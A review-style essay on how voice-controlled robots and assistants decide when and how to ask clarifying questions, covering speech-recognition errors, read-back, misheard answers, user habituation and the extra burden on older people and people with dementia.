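The findings about ambiguity should apply fairly well to speech. "Bring me the cup" is just as ambiguous aloud as in writing, unless the speaker points, and a model that guesses when given perfect text will probably also guess when given a transcript. The methods for detecting doubt carry over less well, because a misheard command can look clear. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't apply if the designer calibrated it on typed requests and people then speak to the robot. If the recogniser loses a word that determines the right action, that action may not be among the options.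 None of the text tests measures side talk.

*Pardon?* (2026) comes closer to the problem by testing audio language models on recordings from which the researchers removed information needed to answer. A model gets full marks if it asks for the missing part or explains that it can't answer because part of the audio is missing. It gets half marks for refusing without giving the gap as the reason, and it fails if it answers confidently. This is a good test for commands cut short by noise, such as "turn on the heater for". It can't show whether a model would notice that it had heard "fifty" instead of "fifteen", because that error leaves no gap.

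The planner needs other possible transcripts of the command to catch that kind of error. *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding* (2021) describes a rule under which a voice assistant treats a command as ambiguous if two transcripts differ slightly, have similar confidence and would lead to different values, such as "thirteen minutes" and "thirty minutes". The assistant has no reason to ask if the difference wouldn't change what it does.

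A designer could build the same idea into a multiple-choice planner. Suppose the recogniser gives "fifteen" a probability of 0.55 and "fifty" 0.40. A planner that receives only "fifteen" might give a fifteen-minute timer a score of 0.98 and set it without asking. If it plans for both transcripts and multiplies each score by the recogniser's probability, fifteen minutes gets about 0.54 and fifty gets 0.39. Both pass the 0.30 cut-off from the earlier example, so the robot asks. The guarantee would hold only if the designer calculated the cut-off in the same way, from recordings of spoken commands in similar rooms.

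Another approach is to ask before the command reaches the planner. In *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026), a system called PARDON estimates for each recognised token whether hearing it again would improve the transcript. It also estimates whether the recogniser has dropped words, which an ordinary confidence score can't show. When it finds speech damaged by noise, it asks the speaker to repeat only those words, and a language model inserts them into the transcript. But the same recogniser transcribes the repetition, so this should help more with a burst of noise than with a voice the recogniser always mishears.

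## How should the machine ask, and can it trust the answer?

A question prevents a wrong action only if the machine gets a usable answer. The machine can ask the speaker to repeat the command, answer yes or no, choose between named options, or repeat only the doubtful word. It can also point at an object or announce its plan as it starts. Some of these checks catch mistakes that others miss, and some lead to replies that are much easier to mishear.

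### Asking people to repeat themselves

Asking "Could you repeat that?" works badly when the machine has understood nothing. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, tested ten responses in a telephone system for booking conference rooms. The 46 participants held 449 conversations with it. For one group, the system picked a response at random whenever it could not interpret the caller. A response succeeded if the system correctly understood the caller's next words. The table shows eight of the ten responses.

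| Response | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Move on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Explain the situation and give sample answers | 58.5% |
| Give sample answers only | 56.5% |
| Repeat the original question | 49.2% |
| Ask the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Say only that it did not understand | 35.7% |
| Ask the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stay silent | 31.2% |

Each response occurred only 46 to 90 times, so adjacent rows in the table could easily change order with more data. But the gap between moving on and asking for a repeat is too large to be due to chance, and asking for a repeat did barely better than silence.

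One reason is that many callers had used words the system didn't know. It could handle "cancel reservation" but not "erase reservation", so repeating "erase reservation" perfectly would fail again. Speech recognition caused 62% of the failures, and in those cases a repeat often fails for the same reason as the first attempt, such as an accent the recogniser handles poorly. Bohus and Rudnicky also found that one error made another more likely in the caller's next turn.

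For the other group, Bohus listened to the calls and chose each response himself within a second or two. Asking for a repeat then worked 53.0% of the time. A repeat makes sense after a passing noise such as a slammed door, and he could hear when that had happened. Non-native English speakers completed 57.4% of tasks with his choices and 31.6% with random ones. Native speakers completed 85.2% either way. A home robot could copy part of this by asking for a repeat when its microphone picks up a clattering pan and changing the question when the room is quiet.

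Moving on worked best partly because it gave callers something easier to answer. If the system didn't catch whether a caller wanted a small or large room, it offered a particular room. A robot can't skip a detail that determines where it pours the bleach, but it can ask "The sink or the bucket?" instead of "What did you say?"

The recogniser in this experiment got 25.6% of words wrong, which is poor for a telephone system today but close to what Saini and colleagues found for distant speech in moderate noise. Words that the system misinterpreted reduced a caller's chance of success about 2.2 times as strongly as words it failed to interpret at all, which gives a rough measure of the harm from guessing. The callers were making room bookings, which people can cancel, so the ratio should be far higher for irreversible actions.

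### A yes, a no or a choice

In *Resolution of Referential Ambiguity in Human-Robot Dialogue Using Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Pragmatics*, Williams and Scheutz asked 30 people online how a robot should respond to "pick up the mug" when several mugs were on the table. With two mugs, 70% wanted it to name both, as in "Would you like the red mug or the orange mug?" With three, only 20% wanted a list, and the rest preferred "Which mug would you like?" With four to six, between 7% and 13% wanted a list.

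People also liked a question that showed the robot understood the purpose of the request. Asked about a red and a green mug, 80% preferred "Would you like…" to "Do you mean…". But they were comparing written sentences, not answering a robot aloud, and their preferences don't show which wording leads to fewer mistakes.

Naming the options makes the robot less likely to mistake background conversation for an answer, because people often say "yes" or "right" but seldom "the orange mug". The participants had no reason to consider this safety advantage. However, the list may leave out what the speaker wants, so before an irreversible action the robot should add "or something else?"

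Options that sound alike need names that sound different. If a machine can't tell whether it heard "fifteen minutes" or "fifty minutes" and asks "Fifteen or fifty?", it may mishear the reply in the same way. It can avoid this by asking "A quarter of an hour, or nearly an hour?" or by asking for the digits one at a time.

Some robots choose the question that should remove the most uncertainty. Researchers usually measure uncertainty as entropy,

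H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of each possibility. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Suppose a robot gives four cups probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.85 bits. A clear answer to "Which cup?" removes all of it, while a clear answer to "The red one?", about the likeliest cup, removes 0.97 bits on average. If the robot hears "yes" and "no" correctly only 80% of the time, the second figure drops to 0.27.

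A robot can sometimes prevent more harm by asking a question that removes less uncertainty. Suppose it is unsure which of three bottles to empty into a bucket, and assigns a 45% probability each to water and vinegar and 10% to bleach. Confusing water with vinegar would do little damage. "Do you mean the water?" removes about twice as much uncertainty as "Do you mean the bleach?", but it rules out bleach only if the answer is "yes", which has a 45% chance. If the robot asks about the bleach, it has a 90% chance of hearing "no", and can then pour either of the other two without risking serious harm.

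### One word or the whole command

When most of a command is clear, the machine can ask about the rest. *Towards Overcoming Miscommunication in Situated Dialogue by Asking Questions* (Marge and Rudnicky, 2011) covers how people do this when one gives another directions. In one recorded conversation, the follower caught only part of an instruction and repeated "over the top of the", and the other person supplied the missing words, "slate mountain". Marge and Rudnicky proposed that robots ask about single words when they may have misheard, and about objects or plans when the words are clear but ambiguous. They did not test the scheme on a robot.

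A question about one word saves the speaker effort, but it only helps if the machine has already detected uncertainty about what it heard. If the recogniser drops "don't" from "don't unlock the door" with high confidence, the machine has no uncertain word to ask about. Stating the whole action, as in "I'm going to unlock the front door. Is that right?", lets the speaker catch the error because she knows what she said. "Shall I go ahead?" would not reveal the error because it doesn't name the action.

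Pilots and nurses use the same method, which they call read-back. A pilot repeats the altitude the controller has just given, and the controller listens for mistakes. A nurse who takes an order for medicine by telephone repeats the drug and the dose to the doctor. Both often say the digits of a number separately, so that fifteen becomes "one five" and can't be mistaken for fifty. A robot should also say digits separately, because its owner can mishear a number as easily as it can.

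Read-back prevents only the errors that the user notices. If a machine gets 4% of commands wrong and its user misses one wrong read-back in ten, 0.4% of commands still lead to a wrong action. This is well within the 3% allowed by the high-risk threshold of 97%. But to meet the 99.97% threshold for switching off a moving car's headlights, the user would have to miss fewer than one wrong read-back in 130. Someone who has heard a hundred correct read-backs in a row is unlikely to listen that closely.

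An air traffic controller who hears a correct read-back may say nothing, and the pilot carries on. In a home, however, silence may mean the user has left the room, so the machine should wait for a clear "yes" before taking an irreversible action.

A read-back can include facts the speaker may have overlooked. In one of Marge and Rudnicky's examples, a person tells a robot to search three rooms along a hallway, and the robot replies that the hallway has only one door and asks whether to search it anyway. A car could say, "We're moving at 100 kilometres an hour. Turn off the headlights?"

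### Pointing and announcing

Two identical spoons are hard to distinguish in words. In *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, Whitney, Rosen and colleagues had a Brown University robot point at an object and ask "this one?" Sixteen people each made 54 requests for bowls, markers and spoons on a table, using speech and gestures. The robot followed one of three policies: never ask, always ask at least once, or ask only when it calculated that a question was worth the time.

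For half the participants, identical objects lay 15 centimetres apart and the person stood more than three metres away, so it was hard to tell from their gestures which object they meant. Asking only when unsure was then 11.1% more accurate than never asking, and about a second faster than always asking. For the other half, the objects were far apart and all three policies were right more than 97% of the time, so always asking wasted over three seconds per request.

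The robot's questions also led six of the 16 people to believe that it understood phrases such as "to the left of the bowl". It ignored these phrases, but usually found the right object anyway by asking questions. This mistaken belief is harmless when the robot is handling spoons, but someone who trusts a robot to understand "the bottle to the left of the bleach" may not watch which bottle it picks up.

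In *Mixed Reality as a Bidirectional Communication Interface for Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues compared ways for a robot to indicate which object it means. Eighty people each made 18 requests while wearing a headset that can display virtual objects in the room. One group's robot asked no questions, the second group's robot pointed or looked at an object, and the third group's robot marked the object with a virtual sphere.

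| Robot's behaviour | Right object | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 72% | 7.6 seconds |
| Points or looks | 82% | 8.1 seconds |
| Marks the object in the headset | 93% | 5.1 seconds |

The virtual sphere was quicker because the robot didn't have to move its arm, and clearer than a glance, which is hard to follow when objects are close together. Few people will wear a headset for everyday requests, but a spot of light on the object could also show which one the robot means. Rosen and colleagues mention an earlier comparison by Sibirtseva and colleagues, in which an overhead projector was more accurate than a headset and people preferred it. Even the best method Rosen and colleagues tested led to the wrong object 7% of the time, so an irreversible action would need a further check.

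Sometimes the robot can work out what the person meant by looking again. Tech Briefs' *What Can Dogs Tell Us About How Robots Can Locate Objects* describes a newer fetching robot that combines speech with the person's gestures and can move to get a better view before it chooses an object.

The quickest check is to state the plan while starting it. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022), a simulated robot is told "Get the vase" when there is a plastic vase and a fragile one that it isn't allowed to touch. It says that it assumes the person means the plastic vase, explains that it can't get the fragile one, and sets off. The user loses no time if the guess is right. But the person may have meant a third vase that the robot hasn't seen, and the paper suggests waiting for confirmation where a wrong guess could have very serious consequences.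 The method suits fetching, because the robot can turn back, but not pouring, because some of the liquid may land before the user can object.

### When the machine mishears the answer

A reply is speech too, and the machine may mishear it. Let p be the probability that the machine has understood the command, and a the probability that it hears a "yes" or "no" correctly. If it hears "yes", the probability that it was right becomes

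pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

With p at 0.80 and a at 0.95, this is 0.76/0.77, or about 99%. With a at 0.80, it is 0.64/0.68, or 94%, which is too low for an action that needs 97%. To reach 97% with p still at 0.80, the machine must hear answers correctly at least 89% of the time. Switching off the headlights, which has a threshold of 99.97%, would require it to hear them correctly 99.9% of the time.

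A "no" can be even less informative. If a machine is 80% sure of a command and hears answers with 80% accuracy, it is only 50% sure after hearing "no", because a misheard "yes" is as likely as a real "no". It should then ask in another way or drop the action.

The formula assumes that the speaker understood the question and answered truthfully, and that the answer concerns the thing in doubt. In Latif and colleagues' delivery example, the lowest estimate was 0.55, for the house number. A "yes" to "Is it number one five?", heard with 95% accuracy, raises it to 0.96. Even if the reply also proves that the person was talking to the machine, the combined probability is only 0.81, because the probability that the speaker is the account holder is still 0.85. A stranger can say "yes" just as easily, so a second "yes" would not address that doubt, but a PIN would.

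Whitney and colleagues expected the robot that always asked questions to be the most accurate when the objects were close together. Its average accuracy was slightly lower than that of the robot that asked only when unsure, though the difference could be chance. Misheard answers reduced its accuracy, because the speech recogniser repeatedly turned "yes" into "hand" and each extra question could produce another such error. The robot's model was based on the assumption that people would answer truthfully 99% of the time, with no separate allowance for mishearing. If a robot treats answers as 99% reliable but hears only 80% of them correctly, a "yes" will raise its confidence from 80% to 99.7%, when it should rise only to 94%.

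That recogniser is old, but those that Tay and colleagues tested in 2026 still had high error rates on clips of fewer than six words, and a "yes" is only one word. The answer also tends to come from the same person in the same noisy room as the command that caused the doubt. A designer should therefore measure how accurately the machine recognises answers that follow a misheard command, rather than answers in general.

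The Echo that sent a couple's conversation to one of the husband's employees had a different problem, because nobody was answering it. CBS News' *Amazon* reports that the conversation was about hardwood floors and that the employee thought someone had hacked the device. According to Pullen, the employee called the wife from Seattle and told her to unplug her Alexa devices at once. The Echo's checks had all passed, and the employee was the first person to notice the mistake.

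According to Amazon, the device asked "To whom?" and then said the contact's name followed by "right?" Only the second question asked for confirmation, and it had two weaknesses. It checked the name without mentioning that the device was about to send a recording, and the word the device was listening for is very common in conversation.

Amazon called the string of events unlikely, but the four mistakes were not independent. The same conversation caused all of them, and the last three could happen only because the first had woken the device. If the mistakes had been independent, and the device made each one time in 100, all four would coincide only once in 100 million times.

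A device can trust a distinctive phrase more than a "yes" because background speech is less likely to resemble it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone actually made the request the device heard. If someone did, the device hears their "yes" 95% of the time. If no one did, it still picks up a "yes" from the background 10% of the time. Hearing "yes" therefore raises the probability that the request was real to only 70%. If the device instead requires a phrase such as "send the recording", which background speech resembles once in 1,000 times, hearing it raises the probability to 99.6%. This is the reasoning behind commit words, and it also applies to answers to the device's questions.

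### Questions that suggest willingness

Asking for details can imply that the machine is prepared to obey. If someone tells a robot to punch "the student" and it asks whether they mean Alice or Bob, it sounds ready to punch one of them. If it then refuses to punch Alice, it may still seem willing to punch Bob. Jackson and Williams explain that people normally ask only for information they need, so listeners infer that the answer will affect what the robot does.

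They tested this with 80 people, who each watched one of two videos. In both, a man alone in an office tells a humanoid robot to steal the cash box. In one video, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says that it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden. Viewers of the first video were more likely to think that the robot would consider the theft permissible. They also judged the theft itself to be more permissible.

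The evidence for the first effect was much stronger. Jackson and Williams report Bayes factors, which give how many times more likely the results are if there is a real difference than if there is none. The factor was about 12,900 for what people thought the robot would accept and 18.7 for their own judgement of the theft.

The first video ended with the question, so viewers never saw the robot refuse. Jackson and Williams accept that a refusal might have narrowed the gap, but they doubt it would have closed it. There was also no video in which the robot neither asked nor refused, so the comparison can't separate the harm done by the question from the good done by an explicit refusal. However, they cite earlier studies in which people came to see an action as more acceptable after a robot asked for details about it.

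Their remedy is for the robot to check every reading of an ambiguous command before asking anything. It simulates each one and looks for forbidden actions, forbidden results and practical obstacles. If several readings pass, it asks the speaker to choose among them. If only one passes, it says which reading it is assuming and starts, as with the plastic vase. If none pass, it explains what is wrong with each.

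This would work well for the bleach. If one bucket already contains a cleaner that reacts with bleach, the robot should say that it can't pour bleach into that bucket and then ask about the other one, rather than asking "This bucket or that one?" Unlike the simulated robot with the vases, it should wait for the answer, because pouring is irreversible.

A refusal should also state what the machine heard, because the speaker may never have given the harmful command. If a parent says "don't turn on the gas" and the robot replies "I can't turn on the gas while the children are alone," she can tell that it missed the word "don't." If it only said "I can't do that," she wouldn't know which command it was refusing.

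### Measuring whether the question worked

Counting how often a machine asks questions can make it look safer than it is, because asking is only the first step in correcting a mistake. Ivry and colleagues separate asking from correcting in TRACE, a procedure for testing voice agents published in September 2026. The tester gives an agent the same task twice, once with the original recording and once with a version damaged by noise or a gap, then follows each conversation to its end and checks every action.

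In their example, a user asks for a delivery to fifteen Oak Street, and the tester replaces "fifteen" with silence. The agent passes only if it ends with one correct order and has done nothing forbidden along the way. An agent that orders to the wrong address, cancels and reorders correctly fails, even though it reached the goal. An agent that guesses "fifteen" without asking also fails, even though the guess is right. Both rules suit irreversible actions, because a robot can't undo a pour and an agent that guesses correctly once may be wrong the next time.

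Ivry and colleagues illustrate the scoring with invented results for ten recordings.

| Hypothetical result | Original recording | Number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ended with the correct order | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Did something forbidden | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Succeeded | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Recovered after a question or correction | 1 of 1 | 6 of 8 |
| Extra turns for the user, on average | 0.1 | 0.8 |

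With the number removed, the imaginary agent asks in eight cases, but two users give up without answering. In the other two cases it guesses. It succeeds in 60% of cases, but a test that counted only questions would give it 80%, as would one that looked only at the final orders. These figures illustrate how the scoring works and are not evidence about any real agent.

The recovery rate of six in eight corresponds to q, the probability in Latif and colleagues' formula that a question settles the matter. Designers who now have to guess q could measure it this way. But the rate can mislead on its own because it leaves out every case in which the agent should have asked and didn't. An agent that asks only when the answer is easy to get would score well.

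A designer can also use TRACE to compare two ways of asking. If an agent often fails to get the number when it asks for the whole instruction again, the designer can change the question to "What is the street number?" and run the same recordings through both versions. In the published example, however, the user's replies have no added noise. Ivry and colleagues warn that a test with noise only in the first instruction may miss failures caused by noisy replies. For a kitchen robot, the tester should leave the extractor fan running while the user answers.

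## How much questioning will people accept?

Asking before acting makes a machine safer only as long as its user pays attention to the questions. A user who finds them tiresome may answer without thinking or switch the machine off. How many questions people will accept depends on what is at stake, how often the machine would be right without asking, and how hard it is for them to answer.

### How often people question each other

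Ivanova and colleagues cite clarification rates of about 4% in spontaneous conversation and 11% when one person follows another's instructions. The 4% figure is second-hand and may come from older work on everyday speech. The 11% figure matches the rate in a single game, CoDraw, in which one player describes a clip-art scene and the other tries to reproduce it. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024) reports that about 11% of the second player's utterances asked for clarification. Cooking with a robot could produce a very different rate.

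Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, examined 100 conversations from Minecraft, a game of building with blocks. An "architect" who can see the target structure tells a "builder" what to do. Clarification questions made up 3.1% of utterances, and requests for confirmation such as "like this?" made up 3.7%, or about four questions of either kind per conversation. (The paper's own total of 3,343 utterances would give 5.4% and 6.5%, so the percentages probably count smaller units.)

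The Minecraft players hardly ever asked for clarification when a phrase could refer to several things. When one architect said to put a block on each side of "the previous one", the builder guessed, got it wrong and had to redo the work. A language model given the same conversation asked which block the architect meant. Guessing is sensible in Minecraft because a misplaced block is easy to remove, so the players' low rate of asking is weak evidence of how often an assistant should ask before an irreversible action.

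People also disagree about when a question is necessary. Madureira and Schlangen showed three people 90 moments from CoDraw, in half of which the original player had asked for clarification. One of the three would have asked at 36% of the moments and another at 85%. Their agreement averaged 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was a small pilot, and the three were reading someone else's conversation. But the paper also cites work by Stoyanchev and colleagues in which three annotators agreed only 39% of the time on dialogues where a speech recogniser had lost some of the words.

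People differ in how often they ask for clarification, which makes human behaviour a poor guide for training a robot. In *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction* (2024), Madureira and Schlangen found that models failed to learn a good policy for when to ask, though they did better at learning what to ask about. Designers who want a robot to ask as often as a person does must first decide which person's behaviour it should match.

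### How people react to a robot that asks

For ordinary tasks, people seem to like a robot that acts without checking first, provided it acts correctly. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026) had 32 people work with two robots on two physical tasks, one where errors had mild consequences and one where errors had severe consequences. The robot either confirmed aloud what it had understood or simply acted, and its understanding was either right or wrong. The researchers measured how much effort the communication seemed to take and how well people felt they and the robot understood each other, then interviewed the participants.

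Participants found the interaction least effortful when the robot acted correctly without speaking. When it acted silently and got the request wrong, they had to notice and fix the mistake themselves. In the high-stakes task, they valued spoken confirmation and thought it worth the extra effort. This supports having robots confirm risky actions but not most others.

However, it isn't certain beforehand which of the robot's interpretations are right. Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues give the example of someone at a desk saying "It's dark in here", which probably means "turn on the lamp" in the evening and "open the curtains" in the early morning. The paper also cites earlier findings that people get frustrated when a robot confirms what it has already understood, and expect the confirmations to stop as they and the robot become more familiar with each other. That expectation is reasonable for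 lamps but not for gas taps, which familiarity doesn't make any safer.

*What Can You Say to a Robot?* (Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways for a robot waiter to handle speech problems. The study recruited 120 people and analysed data from 113. Each participant ordered food three times from a robot using one of the three strategies. The table shows average ratings after the first order.

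| Waiter's strategy | Enjoyment (out of 5) | Ease of use (out of 5) | Would use again (out of 5) | Trust in performance (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises and carries on | 3.34 | 3.74 | 3.48 | 4.59 |
| Reports what it heard and asks again | 3.49 | 3.88 | 3.69 | 4.74 |
| Explains its limits before starting | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.00 | 4.83 |

Only the robot that explained its limits in advance did significantly better than the apologetic one, and only on enjoyment and willingness to use it again. Bad luck may have hurt the results of the robot that reported what it had heard. In a random sample of ten interactions per strategy, it misunderstood people seven times, compared with three for the apologetic robot.

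The robot also asked at least one pointless question. A customer asked for the food quickly, and the recogniser added the words "find 500" to the request. The robot promised to hurry, then asked what "find 500" meant. No answer could have changed what it did next, so the question only showed the customer that something had gone wrong.

Even so, some customers wrote that confirmations helped them understand what was going on. One who dealt with the apologetic robot complained, "You're often not sure if it got things right." Only a few of the 64 people who left comments made such remarks, but they suggest a benefit that the ratings may have missed. A confirmation tells users what the machine has understood, even when it has understood correctly.

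People may mind being ignored more than being questioned. In the five lowest-rated interactions for each strategy, Reimann and colleagues found 34 cases in which the robot didn't pick up the person's speech at all and 13 other recognition problems. Customers of the apologetic robot often waited, unsure what had happened. Those whose robot had warned them about its hearing repeated themselves, often with visible frustration. A robot can't ask about speech it didn't detect, but a light that shows when the microphone is picking up speech would tell people when to try again.

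Evidence from software assistants is a little more favourable to questions. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people rated a language-model assistant that asked clarifying questions 5.3 out of 7 for satisfaction, compared with 4.9 for one that didn't. Only 17% felt answering took extra effort. When asked directly, 81% agreed that the questions made them trust the final response more, but the two assistants did not differ significantly on any of the three trust ratings. People may say a question reassures them without trusting the assistant more. Participants also rated a first and a second question about one task, which is very different from living with a robot that asks questions all day.

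### When the robot says no

People like refusals even less. Derner cites a user study by Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), *Should robots comply with our instructions or intentions?*, in which people preferred a robot that tries something over one that refuses. A robot can often do this safely, for example by bringing a glass when someone asks for a mug that isn't there, but not when someone asks it to mix two cleaning products.

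A designer could reflect this dislike by raising the loss for refusals in the robot's decision table. In Derner's table, declining a clear instruction has a loss of 4. Suppose the designer doubles it to 8. If an instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot now declines only when the probability that it is clear is below 2/9, instead of 2/5. Between 2/9 and 2/5, it now asks. The robot refuses less often, but the probability needed to carry out the instruction at once stays at 18/19, though the robot may still give in to someone who insists.

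People may also accept refusals more readily if the robot gives the right explanation. Zhu and Williams asked people how a robot should respond to commands that broke a rule and that it also couldn't carry out. Their results suggest that it should consistently mention the rule. Otherwise, people may try to help it carry out the command. For example, if a robot says only that it can't reach the gas tap, a child may bring it a stool.

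### When people stop listening

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. The user studies above were too short to show whether people stop listening to a robot's questions, but researchers have measured habituation to medical alarms and computer warnings.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital. The more needless alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. People can start to get used to computer security warnings almost at once. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing, but it dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

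But people don't ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded how users of two web browsers responded to warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, but only about 23% of those about malicious software. Certificate warnings were often false alarms, which probably explains part of the difference.

Spoken questions differ from both kinds of warning. A robot can wait for an answer, whereas a nurse may face several alarms at once while looking after other patients. But saying "yes" takes even less effort than clicking, and people can do it without looking up. The studies give good reason to expect that needless questions will make people pay less attention to useful ones, but a designer can't use them to predict how quickly this will happen in a kitchen.

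The form of the question should matter, because a user can answer "Shall I unlock the front door?" with a habitual "yes" but can't answer "Which door?" that way. A robot could therefore ask the user to name the door before an irreversible action, even when it is fairly sure which one she means. Naming the door takes more effort than saying "yes", so such questions have to be rare.

### Thirteen questions a day, or four

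Suppose a household gives its robot 40 commands a day. On recordings, Latif and colleagues' best gate for side talk asked a question in about a third of cases. At that rate, the robot would ask about 13 questions a day, or about 4,700 a year. If a tenth of the commands are high-risk and the robot confirms only those, it would ask 4 questions a day, or about 1,500 a year.

The other nine daily questions may do more harm than good. Suppose the robot misunderstands 4% of high-risk commands, or about 58 a year. If the user misses one in ten of the wrong read-backs, the robot will take about 6 wrong actions a year. If answering 13 questions a day makes her careless and she misses three in ten, it will take about 18. These miss rates are invented, but they show how questions about lamps and music could make the user more likely to miss a dangerous mistake with the oven.

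If the robot didn't confirm the other 36 commands, it would get one or two of them wrong each day at the same error rate. That is tolerable when it plays the wrong song or brings the wrong cup, because the user can correct it. But six serious mistakes a year are still far too many for a gas valve, so confirmation alone isn't enough there.

Derner suggests tracking how often people confirm a proposed action unchanged, although nobody has yet tested this as an indicator. If a user approves 99 out of 100 proposed actions, the robot may be asking too much, or she may have stopped listening, and the approval rate alone can't distinguish the two. Airports test whether bag screeners are paying attention by inserting images of fake weapons into the scans. A robot could similarly read back a harmless action that nobody requested from time to time and see whether the user objects. It would have to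 explain the test immediately afterwards, and too many tests would also annoy the user.

### Who has to answer the most questions

The average is 13 questions a day, but the number varies widely between people. Most of the questions will go to the people whose speech the robot recognises worst, and they may also find it hardest to answer.

*In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2025) describes a small tabletop robot that leads people with dementia through memory exercises about famous buildings and common sayings. Three care professionals and five people with mild to moderate dementia each tried it for about 20 minutes. Each professional gave 27 responses, and the robot asked them to repeat 4%, 15% and 37% of these. The rates were 44%, 52%, 59% and 100% for the four people with dementia whose figures the paper gives.

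Averaged within each group, that is about 19% for the professionals and 64% for the people with dementia. At those rates, an assistant given 40 commands a day would ask a professional to repeat themselves 7 times and someone with dementia 26 times. The groups are tiny, and talk about buildings is harder to follow than a short command, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the difference.

Some of the failures came from low voices and mumbling, and others from pauses that the robot treated as the end of an answer. One man spoke so quietly that the robot often talked over him when he tried to reply. Most participants slowed down or spoke more clearly when the robot failed to hear them, but those with dementia returned to their usual way of speaking after a few more responses. A design that relies on users to adapt their speech will therefore work worst for people with dementia.

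A robot asked an 89-year-old woman to repeat 59% of her responses, and she said she didn't find it annoying. But she had only one session, which she found fun, and a researcher was with her. She might feel differently after a month of repeating herself to turn on the lights.

Studies of how people react to questions often leave out the people who would be asked the most. Reimann and colleagues recruited participants who averaged about 30 years old and had no severe hearing or speech impairments. A designer who sets the number of questions based on these participants' patience could easily choose the wrong number for an 85-year-old with slurred speech.

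Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, review technology for older people. They report that speech recognisers still do worse with older voices in noisy homes, especially when the speech is hesitant or monotone. They recommend explicit confirmation before irreversible actions, such as calling an ambulance, but advise designers to limit unnecessary prompts because staff may disable even a working system if it adds to their workload.

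Calling an ambulance is a difficult case because a question may prevent a needless call that wastes a crew's time, but the person who most needs the ambulance may be unable to answer. More generally, the review advises giving every interaction a series of fallbacks, including a prompt on a screen, another attempt, and finally a human helper. If someone who may have fallen doesn't answer, the assistant should bring in that helper rather than cancel the call.

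### Fewer questions without more risk

The best way to ask people fewer questions is to understand them better. One option is a personal speech model, a recogniser that developers train further on recordings of one person. *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech* (Green, MacDonald and colleagues, 2021) describes such models for 432 people with impaired speech, who each recorded at least 300 short phrases. The models' median word error rate was 4.6%, compared with 31% for a recogniser trained on typical speech.

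That could remove most of the extra burden, but 300 recordings are a lot to ask of someone who tires quickly when speaking. The phrases were also short and read aloud, and a person calling from the floor after a fall won't sound the same. A progressive illness may also change the voice within months. The machine should keep checking how well the model works and go back to asking more often if errors increase.

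Simpler changes can help too. Many of the failures in the dementia trial came from pauses, so the robot could wait longer before deciding that the person has finished. For critical requests, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues suggest a button that the user holds down while speaking. Holding it shows when the command begins and ends, and that the command is meant for the machine. The button won't help someone who can't press it or forgets what it is for.

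Screens have similar limits. One man in Akinrintoyo and Salomons' trial kept reading the text on the robot's tablet to understand its questions, which seems to have helped him, but a care professional warned that on-screen text might be a problem for people in the later stages of dementia. Another person can sometimes help more than any device. The quiet man's carer sat with him and reminded him to speak up, which he found helpful.

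The risky remedy is to lower the confidence the machine needs before it acts. Suppose a designer wants everyone to face about the same number of questions, and so lowers the threshold for high-risk actions from 0.97 to 0.85 for a man with impaired speech. His permitted chance of error rises from 3% to 15%, five times that of his neighbours. If he gives four high-risk commands a day, and the machine's confidence is just above the threshold each time, it would take a wrong action about every other day instead of about once every eight days.

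There is still a case for letting people choose how often the machine questions them. If speaking takes someone breath and effort, each question is a greater burden, and the cost formula would let the machine act on weaker evidence. An adult who understands the danger may also prefer an occasional spill to constant questioning. That argument works for spills on the user's own carpet, but it is much weaker when a mistake could injure someone else or when dementia makes it hard for the user to judge the risk.

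A machine that adjusts its own threshold is more worrying, because it may learn from answers that mean very little. Someone who is confused or eager to please might say "yes" to every question, and after enough of these confirmations the machine would stop asking. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that any personalisation be transparent and reversible, with controls to review, pause or reset it. A stricter safeguard would let the machine learn to ask less about lamps and music, but not about the hob or the front door, however often the user says "yes".
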